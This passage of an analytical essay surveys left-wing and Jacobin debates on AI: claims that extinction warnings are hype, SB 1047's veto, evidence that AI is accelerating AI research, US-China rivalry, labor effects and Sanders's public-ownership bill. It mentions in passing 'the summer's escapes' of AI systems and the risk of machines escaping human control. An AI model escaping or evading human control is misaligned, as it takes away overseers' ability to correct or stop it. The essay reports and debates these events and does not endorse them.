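Altman's behavior is better evidence against the charge that warnings of extinction are hype. In January 2023 he described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us". Testifying under oath in May, he did not mention extinction when senators asked him a similar question, and by November he said he didn't think we would all go extinct. If he had been using extinction to sell his products, he would hardly have dropped the subject just as he had more to sell. He also asked Congress for regulation while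 lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI law. In a later interview, Current Affairs' *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, Lovely conceded that there is "some truth" to the charge and that people had used warnings of extinction as hype in particular cases.

Raji's version fits the policy record better. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to share safety test results only for models that were probably larger than any they had trained so far. Myers West called this kind of threshold a "massive carveout". Markus Anderljung, who works on AI policy at the think tank GovAI, said he would like some rules for current models too, but that it is politically easier to regulate systems nobody has built yet. Companies would also prefer rules that apply only to future systems.

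A bill that would impose real costs on AI companies is a better test of what the industry wants than an open letter. California's SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to adopt safeguards against catastrophes. A company could have been liable if its model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage and its safeguards had fallen short of industry best practice or government standards. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He said in his veto message that a bill aimed only at large, expensive models could create a "false sense of security" (quoted in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Los Angeles Times, 2024).

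In Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), Lovely blames industry lobbying for the veto. He argues that companies did not want to be liable for the harm their models cause but could not say so openly, so they made other arguments, often against versions of the bill that did not exist. Anthropic thought the bill was good on balance, and Elon Musk supported it. Still, it would be odd for so many companies to fight a law about catastrophes if they had been spreading fear to get rules that suited them.

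People inside the companies have since become more outspoken. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Common Dreams quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. His colleague Samuel Marks said that developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible competitors, an explanation close to Lovely's.

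Financial interests can't settle whether the danger is real, which requires examining the risk itself. Companies can profit from a true belief or a false one, and a foundation can spend millions promoting either. Open Philanthropy's money helps explain why so many people study extinction risk, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong. Lovely draws a comparison with ExxonMobil, whose scientists knew by 1977 that its product was warming the planet while the company told the public otherwise. Exxon profited by hiding a real risk, whereas the hype theory holds that AI companies profit from an imaginary one.

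### The hype charge in late 2026

Critics who called the warnings advertising often also said that the products did not work as well as their makers claimed. Myers West and the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Oren Etzioni told Lovely in 2023 that they had seen no convincing evidence that AI systems were becoming more autonomous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seemed to agree that the systems then were not autonomous enough to worry about. This was a reasonable view of the models of 2023, but it no longer describes today's models.

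In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the checks on models in training but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do, studied publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) and found that they were also getting harder to measure.

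Cotra, who now works at METR, reads its November study of Anthropic as evidence that the company has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That threshold requires AI to have roughly doubled the fastest pace of progress that people sustained before AI was much help. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the effect compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though she calls that extrapolation naive.

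The feedback loop that Lovely presented in 2024 as a stylized idea has at least partly begun. AI that speeds up research could still remain under human control, and someone could accept all of these numbers and think extinction very unlikely. But it is no longer plausible that AI is too weak to matter, so a skeptic now has to argue that it will stay under human control.

### Would socialists race too?

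Some effective altruists who read the cover story doubted that a socialist economy would be safer just because it lacked the profit motive. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons without capitalists, and in 1980 it spent a larger share of its national income on research and development than the United States did. It also had the Chernobyl disaster and an anthrax leak in the city of Sverdlovsk. China's government directs much of the country's AI industry for security and growth. The philosopher David Chalmers had already told Lovely that socialist societies would feel strong pressure to build AGI.

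Lovely replied that he had described the world as it is and had made few claims about how another system would behave. But he thinks companies have more reason to race than governments. A company that automates labor can keep the savings, while a government also has to worry about unrest and losing popular support. Governments are also more likely to pay to reduce a risk that everyone shares. One reader, who mostly likes capitalism, supported his view, arguing that planners could spend a fifth of national income on computer chips but probably wouldn't, because they would gain little from it personally.

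Suppose that in the invented example one country would bear a quarter of the $100 trillion loss. Its government then faces an average cost of $25 billion, so it should refuse the shortcut that the company takes, which is worth $10 billion. But if the government thinks a military lead over a rival is worth another $50 billion, it will take the shortcut too, even though the average cost to the world is still $100 billion. Lovely is right that public control removes one incentive to take such risks, but his critics are right that rivalry between states can replace it with another.

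He has since moved toward the critics' view. He told Current Affairs that capitalist competition had driven many recent dangerous practices, but that the deeper cause was "just competition in general", which becomes more frightening between countries. This position is more defensible than "capitalism versus humanity", and it implies that a socialist US government would still need an agreement with China.

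Sanders has been trying to start that conversation. On 29 April 2026 he held a forum at the Capitol with two researchers based in North America, Max Tegmark and David Krueger, and two in China, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, who joined online. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reports that all four thought prominent warnings were not overstated, including Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. Their agreement is not very informative, since Sanders chose the panel. Xue, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, made a more useful point when he called the idea of a race between the two countries an "inaccurate narrative". He would probably say so whether or not it was true, but American companies have an equally obvious interest in saying there is a race.

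Zeng said that current AI systems already pose catastrophic risks because people overestimate how much the systems understand, a point familiar to AI ethics researchers. Sanders's forum covered both this danger of trusting machines too much and the separate danger of machines escaping human control.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen criticized Sen. Bernie Sanders for inviting scientists from China. Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists could meet too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Before the two leaders' talks in May, Sanders called for scientists from both countries to share technical information and agree on "redlines" for dangerous AI behavior, in a statement from his office titled *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*.

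Sanders' position hardened after the summer's escapes. In September he proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and again demanded a pause on advanced AI. He was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He also arranged a private briefing for senators from both parties, with Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra as speakers, as The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported. Sanders also wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies, so the country's best-known socialist now holds both positions that Jacobin's writers have tended to argue for separately.

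### Lovely's book and the left

Lovely warned in 2024 that socialists were "ceding their seat at the table". Two years later, Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* made the same complaint at greater length. It quotes The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, all of which describe language models as machines that predict or rearrange words without understanding them. The essay traces this view to the linguist Emily Bender, who helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrots". It compares the argument to pointing out that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere, which is true but tells you little about what carbon dioxide does.

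Transformer's essay exempts Sanders from its criticism and doesn't mention Jacobin, which would have complicated the picture. Jacobin had put extinction risk on its cover two years earlier, though it also printed a reader's letter that dismissed AI as hype. The essay is fairer about the reasons for left-wing skepticism than its title suggests. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy writer, told its author that the tech industry had a credibility problem after spending a decade on cryptocurrency, which he considers useless for production. The left was right about crypto but probably generalized too much from it.

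The Nation has since helped to publish the opposing view, as co-publisher of Lovely's 2026 book *Obsolete*, according to OR Books' *Obsolete*. Lovely is blunter in the book than in his Jacobin cover story, which reported calls to slow AI down. In *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder* (2026), he says that the only adequate answer to machines that can fully replace human labor is to stop building them. He had looked for milder proposals so that important people would take him seriously, but decided that this meant he was not being serious himself. The Nuclear Freeze movement of the 1980s, which he credits with changing Ronald Reagan's mind about arms control, helped persuade him that stopping was possible.

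The book also revises Lovely's account of the problem. AI safety researchers usually ask how to make a machine do what its makers want and, sometimes, what the makers ought to want. Lovely adds that companies will do only as much of this work as helps them compete, and that countries will use fear of their rivals as a reason to hurry. He calls the combination the "Alignment Polycrisis". This account improves on the cover story because it treats rivalry between states as a distinct part of the problem.

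Jacobin reviewed the book in September 2026 in *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*, which begins with the reviewer's friend, a software engineer who has come to dread hearing colleagues ask, "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" Claude, Anthropic's AI, usually solves the problem within minutes. The friend minds that his colleagues no longer treat him as an authority and that he now feels replaceable, though he doesn't mind having the solution.

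The reviewer says that Lovely approaches obsolescence from the top down, through political economy, while other recent books start with workers. The reviewer also repeats his point that AI cuts across the usual alliances, with Musk and the Service Employees International Union on one side and Andreessen and Nancy Pelosi on the other. This is probably a reference to SB 1047. But Lovely thinks everyone should be able to agree that a tiny, well-funded group is trying to make the rest of us obsolete. The companies are fairly open about this. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", and a company could achieve that without killing anyone.

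## Jacobin on work, and on who should own AI

When an employer brings in AI and the staff end up worse off, Jacobin's writers on work have mostly blamed the employer rather than the technology. They usually cite Harry Braverman, the theorist of deskilling, who was a metalworker as well as an economist. Mark Allison applied Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* to AI in *What a Marxist Classic Can Teach Us About Embracing AI*, which Jacobin published in July 2023.

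Braverman thought a new invention always allows several ways of working, and that whoever has power over production decides which to develop. Under capitalism, owners tend to separate planning a job from doing it. A machinist who reads a drawing and works out how to cut the part does both. If an engineer programs the machine instead, the machinist only loads the metal, and the employer can hire someone cheaper. On this account, AI could also do some good, because workers who controlled production could use it to get rid of drudgery.

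Jason Resnikoff, a labor historian and former organizer for the United Auto Workers, argues in Jacobin's *The Problem With AI Is About Power, Not Technology* (November 2024) that employers use AI to make good jobs worse, and that the end of work is not in sight. Most of his evidence is in a longer version, New Labor Forum's *Contesting the Idea of Progress*. In the second half of the twentieth century, companies bought computers to cut their clerical payrolls. They replaced skilled secretaries with large numbers of poorly paid women who punched cards for the machines, but ended up with more clerical workers, in duller jobs. Resnikoff expects film studios to treat screenwriters much the same way, paying some people to write prompts and others to polish the drafts.

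He adds that "AI" is sometimes cheap labor abroad. At Amazon's "Just Walk Out" stores, where customers left without passing a cash register, workers in India watched the footage and drew up the bills. Workers in the Philippines handled more than 70 percent of the orders that an "AI-driven" system took at American drive-throughs.

Resnikoff also blames unions for believing what employers told them about progress. The United Packinghouse Workers let meat companies bring in power tools in exchange for better retirement benefits and the right to transfer to other jobs. The union's president later said its retraining programs had taught people to be "unemployed at a higher level of skill." Resnikoff wants workers to be able to refuse a machine without feeling that they are holding back progress.

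The history is persuasive, but Resnikoff's claim that AI is less a revolutionary technology than "a story about technology" is now out of date. He was writing about chatbots that could not replace a screenwriter. AI agents can now finish some skilled work without help, as OpenAI's do with research tasks, so an employer who would prefer no workers can sometimes replace them instead of hiring cheaper ones.

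### Control, profit and replacement

In *Meet Your New Robot Boss*, Craig Gent is also more worried about management than about replacement. He studies "algorithmic management," the use of software to supervise workers and make decisions about them. In an Amazon warehouse, for instance, software tracks how fast each person works and pushes them to keep up. Gent argues that such systems undermine workplace organizing, and he wants campaigns to suppress them. He does not fit neatly on either side of the argument about blame, because he objects to what bosses do with computers but does not propose putting this software under better management. His book *Cyberboss* also looks at how workers fight back outside the usual union structures, according to boundary 2 online.

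Vivek Chibber, a Marxist sociologist, is the least worried of the magazine's contributors about AI and jobs. *Is AI Coming for Our Jobs?* (Chibber and Naschek, February 2026) discusses why socialists should want to harness the technology for human flourishing. Chibber accepts that machines destroy particular jobs, but thinks that people who predict mass unemployment forget what happens in the rest of the economy. If AI makes a machine tool cheaper to produce, the factories that buy it can expand and hire. Higher output also raises somebody's income, and that person's spending creates jobs elsewhere. He gives the example of bank tellers, whose numbers rose by perhaps 10 to 15 percent even though cash machines took over much of their work, because banks became more profitable and opened more branches.

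Teller jobs later fell as customers moved to banking on their phones, so the example only partly supports Chibber's argument. The argument also depends on displaced workers being able to do something the new machines cannot. That has been true of every technology so far, but it would not be true of AI that could do both the old jobs and the new ones. Chibber accepts that AI could be different, but thinks history is the best guide we have.

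Chibber also disagrees with many Marxists about what employers want. In a discussion with Naschek about the view that companies choose technology to control workers, he says that control is only a means to profit. Otherwise, he argues, companies would buy machines that helped them watch workers but didn't increase output. The historian David Noble thought companies sometimes came close to doing this. According to The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI*, Noble showed that companies repeatedly chose kinds of automation that moved knowledge from the shop floor to management, even when this made them less efficient. Amazon's warehouses don't show who is right, because software that watches workers also makes them work faster.

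If Chibber is right, a law or union contract that makes bad jobs expensive should lead companies to design better ones, but if Noble is right, companies will resist better jobs even when those jobs are profitable.

In *The Bosses' Oldest Dream*, Lovely traces the AI industry's ambitions back to the first computers, which he says were meant partly to discipline workers. He thinks the industry is now "finishing the job." His book *Obsolete* is about machines that can replace human labor altogether, a prospect that is a much bigger problem for Resnikoff's theory than for Braverman's. Employers would still be making the choice, as Braverman said, but workers with no job to bargain over could not refuse anything. The Marxist economist Paul Sweezy wrote that automation exists to cut costs and that "in all cases it does this by saving labor" (quoted in Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital,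 and AI*).

### Young workers and labor's share

Lovely says that young white-collar workers are "already paying the price." *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published in August 2025 by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, is the best-known evidence for this. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of Americans. They found that since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations had mostly kept their jobs.

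ChatGPT came out just as interest rates were rising and technology companies were regretting their pandemic hiring, so the timing alone proves little. The economists therefore compared workers within the same companies, to remove the effect of a bad year company-wide. The gap remained, which makes AI a more likely cause. But a company short of money may stop hiring junior programmers first even without AI, and this kind of comparison can't fully rule that out.

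Chibber said in February 2026 that AI's effects on employment had been "very, very small." He and Lovely could both be right, since young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. An October 2025 study by the Yale Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the labor market as a whole.

The Stanford result fits the deskilling theory less well. If AI lets a novice do an expert's work, employers should be hiring cheap novices and dropping expensive experts, but the novices were losing out. A call center study that Resnikoff cites gives the theory more support. Workers using AI handled 14.2 percent more calls, and the least experienced gained the most. AI probably deskills some occupations and eliminates entry-level jobs in others.

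The share of American income that goes to workers has fallen since the turn of the century, but the decline began long before ChatGPT, so it doesn't alone support the charge that AI moves income from labor to capital. Economists have blamed the decline on imports, weaker unions and the growing dominance of a few large companies. The AI boom could also lower labor's share without eliminating any jobs, by making chip companies very profitable. To show that AI was replacing paid work, researchers would have to find labor's share falling faster in the companies and industries that adopted AI most.

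### Sanders's plan

In a New York Times op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argued that companies had trained AI on humanity's books, songs and computer code, mostly without permission or payment. He compared this inheritance to oil. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $2 trillion, and Alaska has paid its residents an annual oil dividend for decades.

The bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, followed on 18 June 2026. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI hardware, advanced robots or large models. Each would have to issue new stock to the Treasury until the government held half. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so its existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. The government would get half of every class of stock,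 so founders couldn't keep control through shares with extra votes. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate its AI business from them, which is very little time for a company the size of Google.

A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and choose directors. The president would appoint its members from lists provided by Senate and House leaders, with one seat reserved for a labor representative. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and its directors could pursue these goals even at the expense of profit. With half the votes, the commission could block a decision, but it would need the support of some private shareholders to pass one.

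The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* promises initial payments of more than $1,000 a person. The bill allows Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, which for a $7 trillion fund is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. The source of the cash is less clear, because the fund would own shares, the bill bars payments that would require selling them, and fast-growing AI companies tend to spend their money on data centers rather than dividends.

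Sanders's office also says that if AI stocks fall, the companies will bear the losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the fund would shrink and so would the checks. Alaska's dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

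### The July dispute

Dustin Guastella defends the plan in Jacobin, starting with Sanders's point that the public built AI. He also warns about the $700 billion that investors were expected to put into the industry in 2026. If the investment pays off, he argues, it will do so by making large numbers of workers redundant, and he quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei on the risk of an unemployed or badly paid "underclass." If it fails, the crash could bring down the world economy, and the government will have to step in. Guastella wants any rescue to end in public ownership, unlike the bailouts of 2008.

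His rescue differs from Sanders's tax. Sanders would take shares while they are valuable and pay nothing for them, and his bill forbids using the fund to save a failing AI company. The rescue would have the government spend money in a crash on companies that investors no longer wanted. That may still be better than rescuing them and leaving the owners in place.

Ben Burgis, writing in Jacobin, thinks the case for the public owning more than half of AI companies is stronger than most people realize. He answers complaints about fairness by arguing that executives who predict their products will destroy a large share of existing jobs can hardly object when the public takes part of the company.

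*The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI*, a reply also published in Jacobin, rejects the premise that AI is a neutral source of wealth. It argues that workers are paid partly for what they know, and that this knowledge gives them bargaining power only while employers can't get it more cheaply elsewhere. Investors are spending billions on AI because they hope it will supply that knowledge for less. A public fund would give the state a share of the proceeds, but workers would keep losing bargaining power, so the article calls for a socialist movement against AI itself.

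This objection depends heavily on prices, as an invented example shows. Suppose an employer uses AI to cut its wage bill by $40 million a year and pays a lab $10 million for the service. The lab has costs of $6 million and pays out its entire $4 million profit. If the public owns half the lab, it gets $2 million, or five cents for every dollar of lost wages. The employer keeps most of the gain, and the fund has no claim on that. If the lab has so little competition that it can charge $35 million, the public gets much more.

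| Invented example, $ million a year | Lab charges 10 | Lab charges 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Wages lost | 40 | 40 |
| Gain to the employer | 30 | 5 |
| Lab's costs | 6 | 6 |
| Lab's profit | 4 | 29 |
| Public's half of the profit | 2 | 14.5 |

Even at the higher price, the public recovers only 36 cents on the dollar, and everyone shares that money, including people whose jobs were never at risk. The plan therefore compensates people best when the labs are close to monopolies, but the commission is supposed to promote competition, which would lower the price. To collect any of the employer's $30 million, Congress would need an ordinary tax on the profits of companies that use AI.

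The example also shows why a public stake might make the government less willing to protect workers. The Treasury gets $35 million a year in the example, and it earns more each time another employer cuts its payroll. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that public ownership would encourage the government to relax regulations, tolerate the exploitation of workers and suppress competition to protect the value of its shares. The bill's stated goals are meant to prevent this, but the commissioners would still be under pressure to protect that value because their fund pays every voter $1,000 a year.

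Control could matter more than the dividends. Public directors might block sales to employers who had not reached an agreement with their workers. In the example, this could prevent the loss of some of the $40 million in wages, rather than replacing it afterward. A single lab that did this would lose customers to its rivals, so the commission would want the same rule at every lab. But the bill forbids the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate the conduct of competing companies. There are good antitrust reasons for this clause, but it seems to rule out the most useful thing common ownership could do for workers. It could also hinder the slowdown in AI development that Sanders wants.

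Other contributors agreed that ownership should change but doubted that the state should be the owner. The economist Cecilia Rikap pointed out that people around the world wrote the text that trains these models, so a fund for Americans would repeat the injustice on a national scale. *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It*, in Jacobin, agrees with her that ownership is different from control and would not leave AI to elected officials either. It starts with the people whose lives AI affects and considers how deeply it affects them. Workers whose jobs are at risk may have the largest stake, but Sanders's bill gives labor one seat in seven.

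The August article in Jacobin proposes purpose trusts, which hold a company to serve a stated aim rather than to benefit shareholders. Different trusts could pursue different aims, and no president could take control of all of them at once. That is an advantage when Donald Trump has also suggested federal stakes in AI companies. But trusts that had to sell to the same employers would face the same competition as the half-public lab.

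### Other positions on the left

The Trotskyist site WSWS (2026) attacked Sanders's proposal before the bill came out. It said the state would be a "junior partner" to the oligarchs, while workers would "own nothing, control nothing and decide nothing." With half the votes, the state would be an equal partner, but the complaint about workers is close to the one Jacobin published a month later.

Yanis Varoufakis, Greece's former finance minister, thinks AI is both a bubble and a lasting power (*Can we escape AI slavery?*, 2026). This fits with Guastella's warning about a crash, and it should worry anyone on the left who expects a crash to solve the problem, because railways and the internet both outlived the bubbles that funded them.

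The political theorist Jodi Dean argues in *Capital's Grave* (2025) that capitalism is turning into a kind of neofeudalism, in which owners live increasingly off rents and more and more people work as servants. A lab that could charge $35 million for a service that costs it $6 million would look a lot like one of these owners. Chibber's account of AI is nearly the opposite. He expects companies to keep investing, growing and hiring much as they have since the nineteenth century.

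John Case, a former electronics worker and union organizer, argues against nationalizing AI in *Nationalization* (Case, 2026). The Communist Party USA published the piece on its website, with a note that it does not necessarily reflect the party's position. Case says that AI has outgrown national borders and that ownership by one state would feed the rivalry that Sanders tried to calm by holding a forum with Chinese scientists. Like Rikap, he wants international control. He also thinks that AI will undermine profit. On Marx's theory of surplus value, an employer who replaces workers gains at first, but the source of profit shrinks for all employers as rivals do the same. Case nevertheless shares some of Chibber's calm about jobs, noting that about 60 percent of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

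In his essay in The Ideas Letter, Evgeny Morozov argues that socialists treat technology as a neutral tool that a better owner could use for better goals, a criticism that applies to most of Jacobin's debate. He says the chat window, the fees and the models' polite manner all come from choices that companies made for commercial reasons, and that a public owner would inherit them. He also argues that an assembly couldn't simply vote on what AI should be for, because people's ideas about teaching, writing and friendship are changing as they use it.

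Unlike the writers who want a movement against AI, Morozov wants socialists to build it differently. He imagines cities running open models trained on public documents, under rules that residents set, and artists and archivists making models for endangered languages. People would use these systems for a while and drop the ones they disliked. Morozov takes the design of AI more seriously than Sanders does, but he says little about the employer who could save $40 million in wages and would still be free to buy AI from someone else.
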